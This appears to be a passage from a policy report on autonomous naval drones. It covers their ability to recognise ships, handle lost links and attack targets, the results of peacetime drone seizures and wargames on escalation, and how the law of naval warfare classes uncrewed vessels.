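Attackers can take the risk of a spill into account. After Ukrainian aerial drones hit the Qendil in December 2025, the SBU pointed out that the tanker had been empty. Choosing an empty ship may have been a genuine precaution, or the SBU may have mentioned it to answer expected criticism. Either way, avoiding loaded tankers did not last as a general practice. A naval drone hit the Altura near the Bosporus in March 2026 after the tanker had left Russia with a cargo of oil, and the Aframax Rio was also loaded when it was attacked.

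An autonomous vessel could make some of the same assessments. A loaded tanker sits lower in the water, which a camera can detect. Ships also broadcast their draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, over AIS, but crews enter the figure manually and shadow tankers often switch AIS off. With a model of the currents and a chart of nature reserves, software could estimate where spilled oil would go and whether it would reach a reserve.

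It would have much more trouble predicting how much oil a particular hole would release, or whether anyone would rescue the ship. The Sounion's cargo was saved partly because of a political decision the Houthis made a week after the attack. Governments also have not agreed on how many tonnes of oil on a beach would outweigh the military value of stopping a tanker.

Sparing the cargo could also lead to crew deaths. A drone boat programmed to avoid the cargo tanks would probably target the engine room, where drone boats killed sailors on the Tutor and the MKD Vyom.

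No state appears to have published a requirement that an autonomous vessel assess the risk of a spill. The US Navy's legal handbook gives commanders the duty to avoid unnecessary environmental damage as far as the mission allows. Commanders could turn that duty into limits that software can follow, such as a ban on attacking loaded tankers or any tanker within a set distance of a nature reserve. Software would often be unable to determine whether a tanker was loaded, so the limits would protect the coast only if it had to treat a tanker as loaded whenever this was unclear.

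## What navies' autonomous vessels can decide for themselves

A rule such as "never attack a loaded tanker" works only if the vessel's software can apply it. An autonomous vessel runs several programs, and navies have developed some of them much further than others, so a boat that can cross an ocean by itself may still mistake a freighter for a corvette.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | How far navies use it |
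|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a route and avoiding collisions | Chart, position, radar, cameras | Course and speed | Long sea trials, and patrols by small boats |
| Recognising other ships | Radar, cameras, AIS | A label and a level of confidence | Surveillance and minehunting |
| Acting when the link fails | Time since the last message, preset orders | Stop, return, carry on or sink itself | Probably common, but navies rarely publish the settings |
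| Coordinating several boats | Position and condition of each boat | A task for each boat | Demonstrations and exercises |
| Choosing and attacking a target | Labels, plus the commander's limits | A target and an order to attack | Tests, with no confirmed attack on a ship in combat |

### Finding a way through traffic

All ships follow the same international collision regulations. Some of these rules are easy to program. For example, when two motor vessels cross, the vessel with the other on its right must give way. Others require judgement, such as the duty to act early and as good seamanship demands.

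*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn that judgement into numbers. Its planner tries many straight legs between the ship and its destination. At points along each leg, a model scores the risks of collision and grounding from 0 to 1, based on how likely each is and how bad it would be. Suppose there is an 8% chance of minor damage from a collision and a 2% chance of severe damage, and the designers weight these outcomes at 0.25 and 1. The collision score is then 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.04. If the grounding score is 0.10, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10), or about 0.14. The planner favours short, straight and safe routes, and rejects any leg on which the risk exceeds a fixed limit at any point.

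Gezer and colleagues tested the planner only in a simulated harbour entry. Its formula treats hazards as independent and covers only those the designers listed. A naval drone could avoid every collision and still cross a foreign warship's bow in a way that the warship's captain takes for an attack. The planner would not avoid that danger unless somebody had listed it.

American uncrewed vessels have sailed long distances with little human help. By early 2019, the Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with only brief visits from technicians. In 2021 the Nomad, one of the Overlord ships, sailed about 4,400 nautical miles (8,100 kilometres) from the Gulf of Mexico to California, 98% of it in autonomous mode according to the Pentagon. People steered it through the Panama Canal. The 98% figure does not measure how well the software steered.

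More recent trials tested whether medium vessels could perceive their surroundings, follow the collision regulations and complete a long mission, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The Navy ordered 30 vessels afterwards, but its announcement includes no trial results, such as the number of near misses.

An accident in July 2025 shows how this function can fail. During a test off California, a drone boat stalled, and another hit it at speed while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat running into a grey one that was adrift. One was a GARC from BlackSea and the other was from Saronic, which makes the Corsair. Nobody was aboard either boat. Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed this accident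 and an earlier one on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so it is not publicly known whether the moving boat failed to detect the other or failed to turn.

No collision between a naval drone and a foreign warship is known to have caused an escalation, so the risk is hypothetical. But crews have good reason to fear small boats that come too close, and they sometimes fire by mistake. In July 2012, guards on the American supply ship Rappahannock killed an Indian fisherman off Dubai after his boat approached. To a ship's crew, a drone boat with a steering fault would look much like a one-way attack drone.

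### Recognising other ships

A vessel's software combines radar echoes, camera images and AIS signals into a list of nearby ships, and gives each one a label and a confidence level. Waves also return radar echoes, which can hide a wooden fishing boat. A camera two metres above the water has a horizon only about five kilometres away, and spray, darkness and glare reduce what it can see.

When targets are rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the vessels it identifies as targets. Suppose a drone boat searches waters that contain one enemy corvette and 200 other vessels. Its software recognises the corvette 95% of the time and mistakes 2% of the other vessels for it. It will mislabel about four of the others, so a vessel labelled as the corvette has only about a one in five chance of being it. If the software mistook only one in a thousand of the other vessels, the chance would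 be more than 80%. Intelligence that narrowed the search to an area with ten ships, including the corvette, would help about as much. These figures are invented, and navies do not publish the real ones.

Decoys have already caused a weapon to hit the wrong ship. In the Falklands War in 1982, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles towards the British fleet. A frigate launched chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, and the missiles then apparently locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned merchant ship. Twelve people died. Britain and Argentina were already at war, so the mistake did not draw in another country, but the missiles could just as easily have hit a neutral freighter in the same place.

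Software that relied on AIS would often be wrong too. Shadow tankers and warships switch it off, and anyone can broadcast a false identity. In June 2021 false AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol while both were moored in Odesa. The tracks had no consequences, but they might have triggered an alarm in a system that relied on AIS. Treating a missing AIS signal as a sign of hostility would also be dangerous, because small fishing boats often carry no AIS.

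Navies mainly let uncrewed vessels identify objects where a mistake would do little harm or a person checks the result. In the Royal Navy's newer minehunting system, an uncrewed boat tows a sonar and software marks suspicious objects, which an operator examines before anyone destroys them. The US Navy has used Saildrone Voyagers, uncrewed surveillance vessels, to look for drug smugglers in the Caribbean. Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?* warns that if a Voyager mistook civilians for smugglers, American forces might attack the civilians, but it gives no case of this happening. In such an accident, the drone would only misidentify the civilians, and people would decide to fire, as American leaders did after false reports of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

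### When the link fails

A vessel that loses contact with its operator needs a preset instruction, and every option has a drawback. If it stops, it may drift into a harbour or into enemy hands. Returning home requires navigating without satellite signals if the enemy is jamming those too. Sinking itself would prevent most of these problems but would destroy a boat that might have regained its link a minute later. Continuing the mission is the riskiest option for everyone else.

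In the clearest known case of a lost link, a Ukrainian drone boat exploded in Constanța, which could have caused accidental escalation if Romania had treated the explosion as an attack.

Unintended commands can be as dangerous as missing ones. In June 2025 a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command". The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. It paused the exercise and added safety procedures. The same accident beside a foreign patrol boat could have looked deliberate, though no such incident is known.

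In *Ships or Munitions*, Marchant (2026) proposes that small attack boats that lose their signal to jamming could navigate to a preset position, then find and attack targets with their own sensors. He cites the analyst Bryan Clark, who considers existing technology good enough for boats to keep operating under jamming. But Clark also told Reuters after the test accidents that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could do. Under Marchant's proposal, an enemy could also turn a remotely controlled boat into a fully autonomous weapon by jamming it, when the navy operating it might have preferred it to stop.

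The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) says that only repeated exercises with the fleet can answer certain questions, including how commanders should use medium vessels when communications degrade.

Underwater vessels lose contact whenever they dive. García García and colleagues note that their designers therefore usually give them more autonomy, and that some drones can wait for weeks or months in a low-power mode. A crisis might begin and end while a submerged drone is still following orders it received beforehand. When there is a link, operators can control these vessels from far away. In 2025 the Royal Navy controlled the Excalibur, a 12-metre experimental underwater vessel in British waters, from Australia.

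### Several boats at once

Software that coordinates a group of boats uses the position, condition and sensor data of every boat to assign each one a task. In 2014 the US Navy's research office ran a trial with up to 13 boats on the James River in Virginia. The boats, some of which steered themselves, escorted a ship and moved to block an approaching vessel. In a second trial in 2016, four boats patrolled an area and selected one of the group to inspect an unknown vessel while the others continued patrolling. People supervised both trials.

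In China's best-known demonstration, in 2018, the company Yunzhou Tech moved 56 small boats in formation among islands off Guangdong. The video shows the boats keeping their places, but nobody was jamming them or shooting at them, so the task was much easier than fighting. The Taiwanese shipbuilder CSBC advertises that one control station can handle dozens of its Endeavor Manta boats, but that figure doesn't show how much attention an operator could give to each target.

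After the July 2025 collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to Reuters. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the American vessels. The company said it stood behind its product's safety, and the Pentagon did not explain the pause.

Autonomous boats operating as a group can spread one boat's mistake to the others. If one boat labels a neutral tanker as an enemy ship and shares the label, ten boats may attack it. Human crews can also share false reports, but officers on the other ships would have some chance to doubt them. No group of autonomous boats is known to have attacked a ship because of a shared false label.

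Critics also worry about groups of drones that only watch. Klare told Responsible Statecraft that autonomous submarines could track an adversary's missile submarines, which raises the same danger of early nuclear use that Posen described. This is less of a concern for now because most underwater drones are too slow to follow a submarine for long, but a government might still react if it merely believed its submarines were being followed.

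### Choosing and attacking a target

To attack with full autonomy, software has to combine its identification of a ship with the commander's limits, so every weakness in recognising ships carries over into the decision to attack. According to published sources, navies have mostly stopped short of full autonomy in attack.

The US Navy designed its planned large drone ship to carry missiles but not to decide when to fire them. According to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy keen on containerized payloads to maintain flexibility*, a person on another ship would decide when to attack, much as one destroyer can already fire using another's data. The Navy has since dropped that ship, and the principle may not apply to its successors. The small boats are designed differently. SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms* (2026) notes that the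 GARC could also serve as an expendable, self-guided weapon. Saronic claims that the Corsair can find and intercept targets on its own, but no public test shows how reliably it picks the right ship.

The most detailed account of a fully autonomous attack comes from China. In 2021 researchers at Harbin Engineering University described a test from about 2010 in which an underwater drone detected a dummy submarine, identified it and fired an unarmed torpedo at it without human guidance. The researchers had set up the dummy themselves, which made the task far easier than finding a real submarine among merchant ships, wrecks and whales. In September 2025 China also paraded two types of very large underwater drone, but a parade reveals nothing about their software.

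Less information is available about Russia. Its drone boats have mostly depended on radio links. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, presumably steers itself, since ordinary radio can't reach it at depth. But people would choose its target before launch, and a coastal city would be hard to misidentify. Ukraine also relies mainly on remote control, as its Black Sea attacks showed.

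Almost half of the 60 programmes that García García and colleagues reviewed involve vessels that can carry weapons, but navies seldom say whether those vessels can attack on their own.

### What mines and torpedoes already did

For more than a century, weapons have attacked ships without a person choosing the individual target. A contact mine explodes when any hull touches it. Germany's magnetic mines of 1939 reacted to the steel in a passing ship, and later mines also detected engine noise or the drop in pressure beneath a hull. Some can count ships and let several pass before exploding. The American CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, sat on the seabed, distinguished submarines from surface ships by their sound, and released a homing torpedo only at submarines.

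Homing torpedoes first appeared in combat in 1943. A submarine's crew fired the German T5 towards a convoy escort, and the torpedo then steered towards the loudest propeller noise. Crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing, in case it homed in on their own submarine. Many modern torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can redirect them.

Marchant therefore compares a jammed attack boat to a mine or a missile, weapons whose legal and ethical problems the US military already understands. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that a machine choosing a target is unprecedented, but it leaves out how much further such a boat can travel after launch. A torpedo typically runs for less than an hour, and a mine stays roughly where it was laid. Marchant gives the Corsair a range of 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 kilometres). Covering that distance at ten knots takes about four days,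 during which a target may leave, a ceasefire may begin and hundreds of civilian ships may pass.

Engineers can measure how much magnetism or noise will set off a mine, but image-recognition software on a drone boat learns from examples, and its makers cannot list in advance all the ships, angles and weather that will confuse it. However, a drone boat can examine a target more closely than a mine can, and a navy can recall it while its communications link works. A drone boat that sinks itself after 48 hours would endanger shipping less than a drifting mine.

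A mine can also set off a wider fight, though no one is operating it when it strikes. On 14 April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Gulf. Iran had laid the minefield, but the mine could have hit any ship. The United States matched serial numbers from the minefield to those on mines it had seized from an Iranian vessel, and on 18 April it destroyed two of Iran's oil platforms and sank or crippled several of its ships. American leaders held Iran responsible without asking whether it had meant to hit that ship, and they would probably treat an autonomous boat's mistake the same way.

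### Audits and cancelled programmes

The US Navy has worked on autonomous vessels for decades but put few into service. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, gives several reasons: leaders changed often, crewed ships received most of the money, and the Navy fixed detailed requirements before it had developed the technology. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, but the public version concentrates on organisation and barely covers how well the software works. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reports that in late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one new office.

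The Modular Attack Surface Craft programme lasted only from July 2025 to March 2026, according to SOFX. Under its replacement, three companies will each build ten medium vessels at an average of $40 million per vessel, and the first should arrive by the end of September 2027. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported a first deployment in October.

Buying finished designs from companies is faster but gives the Navy less control over what the vessels do. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the programme will rely on commercial products instead of developing its own software. Officials expect to approve the cybersecurity plans by January 2028, which could be months after the first delivery. An intruder who took over such a vessel could start an incident that neither government wanted, though this is conjecture.

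RUSI's *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain* argues that the Royal Navy should put software-based systems into service early and improve them as it learns. This approach suits software because a navy can change it much faster than a hull. However, test results for one version may not apply to the next, which matters more for software that recognises targets than for software that keeps a course.

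The Orca, the US Navy's large underwater drone, uses software that Boeing had already written for an earlier vehicle, a choice made to save time. GAO found that the Navy had no licences for the data rights and no visibility into the software, and depended on Boeing to change it. The Navy developed the Orca to lay mines, so if one laid them in a neutral shipping lane, officers would need Boeing's help to find out why. The Navy plans to buy more rights.

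## Seized drones and wargames: whether losing a machine provokes less

The view that naval drones calm crises assumes that a government will respond less forcefully to losing a machine than to losing sailors. Peacetime incidents are a better test of this than wars, and in several of them one country seized or destroyed another's unarmed surveillance drone.

### The glider off the Philippines

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Gliders are slow, unarmed underwater drones that measure seawater properties such as temperature and saltiness. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, this happened within 500 yards (460 metres) of the Bowditch,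 and the Chinese crew ignored radio demands to return the glider.

The United States demanded the glider's immediate return and called it legally immune from seizure. Two days later, The Washington Times (2016) reported, the governments had agreed on a handover, and on 20 December a Chinese navy ship returned the glider to an American destroyer near where it was seized. The Pentagon (2016) still called the seizure unlawful. China's foreign ministry blamed American surveillance off the Chinese coast for such incidents, but praised communication between the two militaries as a way to prevent miscalculation.

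China's seizure of the glider was a weak provocation. The glider weighed about 60 kilograms, used commercial technology and was one of about 130 that the US Navy owned, according to Reuters' *China returns underwater drone, US condemns 'unlawful' seizure* (2016). Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote on Twitter that China should keep it.

### Iran and the Saildrones

Late on 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing away a Saildrone Explorer, a small unarmed American surveillance boat, in the Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians dropped the tow line and left after about four hours, according to *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022), from NAVCENT, the American naval command in the Middle East. NAVCENT said the boat had been in international waters. Iranian media said it had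 been spying in Iranian waters, according to *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Hijack Unmanned Vessel* (2022).

On 1 September the frigate Jamaran, which belongs to Iran's regular navy, lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. The American destroyers Nitze and Delbert D. Black, which were nearby, each launched a helicopter. The destroyers stayed with the frigate overnight, and their crews negotiated by radio until the Iranians released the drones at 8 the next morning, 18 hours after taking them, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022). Iranian media said the frigate's crew had repeatedly found the drones in shipping lanes and had warned their operators, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Americans replied that the drones had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane and had worked in the area for more than 200 days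 without incident.

The drones were unarmed and had no crew, but recovering them brought warships and helicopters close to Iranian ships, partly at night. Someone firing by mistake could have killed sailors.

Iran has also released captured sailors without a fight. In January 2016 it seized two American patrol boats that had strayed into its waters and freed their ten crew members after about 15 hours. A nuclear agreement involving both countries was days from taking effect, so each had unusual reasons to keep calm. Still, the case makes it harder to conclude that the Saildrone incidents ended quietly because the vessels had no crew.

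### The drone over the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4A, an aerial surveillance drone worth about $130 million. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Statement* (2019) said the drone was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, while Iran said it had violated Iranian airspace. Because the drone was destroyed, Washington could not demand its return. President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then called them off when aircraft were already in the air, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. Trump wrote that a general had told him the strikes would kill 150 people.

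The United States responded with a cyberattack and new sanctions, and the two countries did not exchange fire. Trump told reporters that having nobody in the drone had made "a big, big difference". This is direct evidence that a leader can be more restrained when the loss is a machine. But by Trump's account, the United States also came within minutes of killing about 150 people in retaliation for the drone.

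Two shootdowns in 2015 give a closer comparison because they involved the same countries and the same border. Lin-Greenberg notes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which it could not do with a dead pilot. But the loss of a crewed aircraft does not always lead to bombing. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans, and the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike.

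The four incidents of 2016, 2019 and 2022, counting the two Saildrone seizures separately, are too few to measure the risk. None led to an exchange of fire, but if each had carried a 10% chance of one, there would still have been about a 66% chance that all four would end without one.

### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran an experiment to try to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. He randomly divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams of three to five, and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis in which a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

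None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, a higher alert level, or fighter escorts for later drone flights. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams all chose strikes. Two targeted military facilities, and the third planned to attack forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of these teams would have sent troops into Katunia to recover the remains, even though they knew this could escalate the crisis.

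If the type of aircraft had made no difference and any three of the seven teams had been equally likely to choose strikes, this exact split would have had a 1 in 35 chance of occurring. That is fairly strong evidence for so small a study. The games alone cannot show whether the players were responding to the deaths or to the presence of a crew, because the scenario with the crewed plane always included four deaths.

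Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers, each of whom read about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose from five responses of increasing severity: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to losing the drone than to losing the crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had survived. This matches the American response in June 2026, when the United States bombed Iranian sites after losing a helicopter whose crew survived.

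The players still worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing after losing a drone would invite further attacks, and one team threatened force if Katunia attacked again. He accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

His experiments tested remotely controlled aircraft. A large drone ship costs far more than a Predator, and its owner might treat the loss more like that of a warship. All the players were American, and his published results do not show how Chinese or Russian officers would react, a question raised in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019).

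### Games with autonomous machines

In a wargame that RAND ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, players could choose how much autonomy to give the machines in their forces. They changed these settings to show resolve, and the machines' speed then led to inadvertent escalation. The report suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate.

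This is a different danger from the one Lin-Greenberg studied. His players had half an hour to discuss how to respond to a loss, whereas fast autonomous systems may fire again before anyone can have that discussion. But the RAND game had no comparison version in which people made the same decisions, so it can show only that such escalation is possible. It also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones because they put lives at stake. Military Times reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's teams, given a choice between a crewed bomber and a similar uncrewed one, likewise chose the crewed bomber to show "skin in the game", while many asked for both.

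Two other studies found smaller effects. In early 2023, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games that randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted artificial intelligence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The games were about artificial intelligence in general, so they provide little evidence about reactions to a drone that has just sunk a ship.

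RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering its economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting. The dissertation also tests whether robotic weapons would make the Russian public more willing to support an intervention, and finds no significant effect. That counts against the idea that leaders will find it easier to win public support for a war fought by machines, at least in the scenario tested.

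### Underwater drones around Taiwan

*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes the most relevant naval game, held over two days in November 2025 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Former American officials, scholars and industry experts played out a crisis over Taiwan, with one team as the United States, another as China, and a third running the game and judging the results. The American team's small long-range underwater drones had to stay submerged and silent, so they steered themselves using artificial intelligence.

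The wargame began with a Taiwanese drone accidentally colliding with a Chinese military aircraft, which crashed. Chinese media reported deaths among its crew, and Chinese fighters then shot down three more drones. A drone accident can kill people on the other side, which runs against the usual argument that losing an uncrewed machine provokes less.

The Chinese team began by imposing an air and sea quarantine on Taiwan. In the second turn, Chinese coast guard ships tried to enforce it, and a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship. The frigate then exploded and sank, apparently after a torpedo or underwater drone hit it. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck Taiwanese bases. It destroyed American drones in the strait without hesitation, and the American team's leader wrote that it showed little concern for escalation in doing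 so.

The frigate had a crew, so the Chinese reaction is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's findings. Still, an undersea weapon of uncertain origin produced the sharpest escalation in the game. That uncertainty did not protect the United States, because the Chinese team assumed the worst. The team's leader thought China would treat an attack by Taiwan's own drones as part of a domestic conflict, but that an American attack would probably lead to a larger exchange of fire.

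The game did not test whether losing the drones alone would have provoked the Americans, because by then China was also blockading Taiwan. It also did not examine how anyone would authorise an individual autonomous attack. It was played only once, and Americans and other experts had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University organised another game, set during a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030, in which the United States and China both had large forces of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these systems even if China refused to. The game compared possible rules and did not measure how players responded to a lost drone.

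| Study | What it compared | How the machines worked |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, wargames | Loss of a drone or a crewed plane | Remote control |
| Lin-Greenberg, survey | The same, with the pilot dead, captured or rescued | Remote control |
| RAND, 2020 | No controlled comparison; players chose the settings | Autonomy |
| RAND, 2026 | War with and without autonomous weapons, in a model | Autonomy |
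| CSIS | Different levels of a rival's artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence in general |
| Garlauskas | No controlled comparison; one game | Autonomy underwater |
| Breaking Defense | Possible safety rules | Both |

None of these studies randomly varied whether a sunk or captured vessel had a crew, so the best evidence that losing an uncrewed craft calms a crisis comes from aircraft. The best naval wargame was not designed to test this.

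### Why cheaper losses may bring more incidents

A government that expects little harm from losing a drone can send more of them to dangerous places. Its rival, expecting little retaliation, can attack them more freely. Lin-Greenberg accepts both points. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they thought retaliation was unlikely. In a talk about his book *The Remote Revolution*, summarised by Boston University's Pardee School, he said that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

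The incidents with Iran give this some support. The 2019 shootdown was the third time in a month that Iran or its allies had fired at an American military drone, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. An Iranian general later said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol plane nearby. If that is true, the drone drew an attack that the plane did not, though it may also have spared the people on board the plane.

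*Aquatic Tiger* shows the same thing from the owner's side. The American team would not risk its few attack submarines at the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, so it sent underwater drones instead. Without the drones, China might have had no American vessels to attack there.

If drones lead to more incidents, the overall risk of escalation could rise even if each incident is less likely to escalate. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed patrols lead to ten incidents over some period, each with a 10% chance of escalating. The chance of at least one escalation is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If drones replaced the crewed patrols and led to forty incidents over the same period, each with a 4% chance of escalating, that chance would be 1 − 0.96⁴⁰, or about 80%.

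In this example the risk over the whole period rises even though each incident is less than half as dangerous. With forty incidents, the chance per incident would have to fall to about 2.6% to bring the overall risk back to 65%.

The severity of the escalations matters too. The crewed patrols would lead to an average of one escalation over the period, and the drones to 1.6. The drones would still do less harm overall if an escalation that began with a drone did less than about 63% as much harm as one that began with a crewed vessel. Lin-Greenberg found that drone incidents provoke milder responses, which suggests that this is possible, but his experiments covered only the first response, not how far a crisis might go afterwards.

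The calculation also assumes that the outcome of one incident does not change the odds of the next, which would often be false. Ten incidents in the same crisis involve the same leaders and tensions, so they may all stay calm or all become dangerous. As an extreme case, suppose the ten crewed incidents belong to one crisis and the forty drone incidents to four, and each crisis has a single chance of escalating, 10% for the crewed crisis and 4% for each drone crisis. The overall risks would then be 10% for crewed vessels and about 15% for drones. Both are far lower than before, but the drone risk is still higher.

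Repeated incidents can also raise the risk. The team that threatened force over a second shootdown had committed itself to a response, which would make a second shootdown more dangerous than the first. Repetition can instead lower the risk if two navies work out a routine for returning each other's drones. The calm handovers of 2016 and 2022 may have helped build such a routine, but nobody has shown that they did.

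### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to know how often incidents happen as well as how they end. They would need counts of the days that crewed and uncrewed vessels spend near a rival's forces, and of every harassment, seizure and attack, including the many that navies never announce. NAVCENT's statement that the Saildrones had operated for more than 200 days without incident is the sort of figure needed, but it covers one area and comes from one side. To show how many incidents the drones had added, navies would also have to record whether each drone replaced a crewed patrol or went where no crewed ship would have gone.

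To distinguish a 10% chance of escalation from a 4% chance with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 280 incidents involving crewed ships and 280 involving drones. Governments may have records of that many minor encounters, but serious ones are much rarer. The comparison would also have to account for navies sending crewed ships and drones on different missions.

Experiments could answer part of the question sooner. A naval version of Lin-Greenberg's study could randomly assign teams to lose a crewed patrol boat, a remotely controlled boat or an autonomous one. It would need Chinese, Russian or Iranian players as well as Americans, and political leaders as well as officers. Each game would have to run for several rounds and let players decide how many vessels to send and whether to attack the other side's, because a game that begins with the loss of a drone cannot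 show whether using a drone made the loss more likely.

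## How the law of naval warfare treats uncrewed vessels

No treaty settles the legal status of uncrewed naval vessels. When China took an American underwater glider in 2016, the United States said the glider was immune from seizure. China's defence ministry replied that its sailors had picked up an unidentified device that might endanger passing ships. In wartime, an uncrewed vessel's legal status also affects what it may do to other ships.

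Much of the law of naval warfare is custom, meaning practices states follow because they accept them as law, and most of its treaties are old. Naval lawyers therefore rely on manuals, which do not bind states. The best known is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which legal and naval experts wrote in a personal capacity. The US Naval War College publishes a newer one, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, whose second edition appeared in 2025.

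In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor who helped write the Newport Manual, says it was started by several experts who had been updating the San Remo Manual. They left because the work was slow and allowed few changes to the rules. The San Remo update began in 2019, and after long delays the International Institute of Humanitarian Law hosted the first meeting of a new expert group in September 2025. The institute does not appear to have published a revised text, so the 1994 rules still stand.

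### Crews on board and crews on shore

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's marks, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A drone boat can meet all but the last two conditions without much trouble, so the dispute is about the officer and the crew.

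The US Navy's legal handbook states that neither the captain nor the crew has to be on board. The Newport Manual takes the same view. Its second edition adds that even a vessel operating without human decisions can have an officer and crew who serve ashore or on another ship, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). *From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, accepts that an officer can command a boat remotely but reads "manned" as requiring sailors aboard. It also argues that a fully autonomous boat fails the requirement for a commissioned officer, because software cannot hold a commission. That second objection is weak, since an officer ashore can send the boat out and answer for what it does, without anyone commissioning the software.

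Both sides appeal to the Paris Declaration of 1856, which abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to raid enemy trade. Heintschel von Heinegg concludes that article 29 concerns military discipline, not where the crew sits. The history fits his reading slightly better, because a navy operator at a console is no more a privateer than a sailor on deck. But the plain meaning of "manned by a crew" favours the stricter reading, that the crew must be aboard.

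Few states have taken a clear position. Australia classes its uncrewed vessels as "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. Ukraine calls its Maguras naval drones or weapons, and there is no public sign that it has registered them as ships. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) considered warship status unlikely, and the idea met considerable opposition among the experts updating the San Remo Manual. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese research group SCSPI, accuses Washington of trying to write the law by itself. The Newport Manual does not independently support the American position, since an American naval college published it and two of its authors work there.

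The Newport Manual makes one exception, classing the expendable, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine steer by remote control as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that article 29 does not mention expendability. The distinction is awkward to apply to the American Corsair. On the Newport approach, the Corsair that rescued a helicopter crew might have been a warship, while the three that blew themselves up at Bandar Abbas were probably weapons.

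### Immunity and the right to attack

*From technology to law* sets out what each label would mean:

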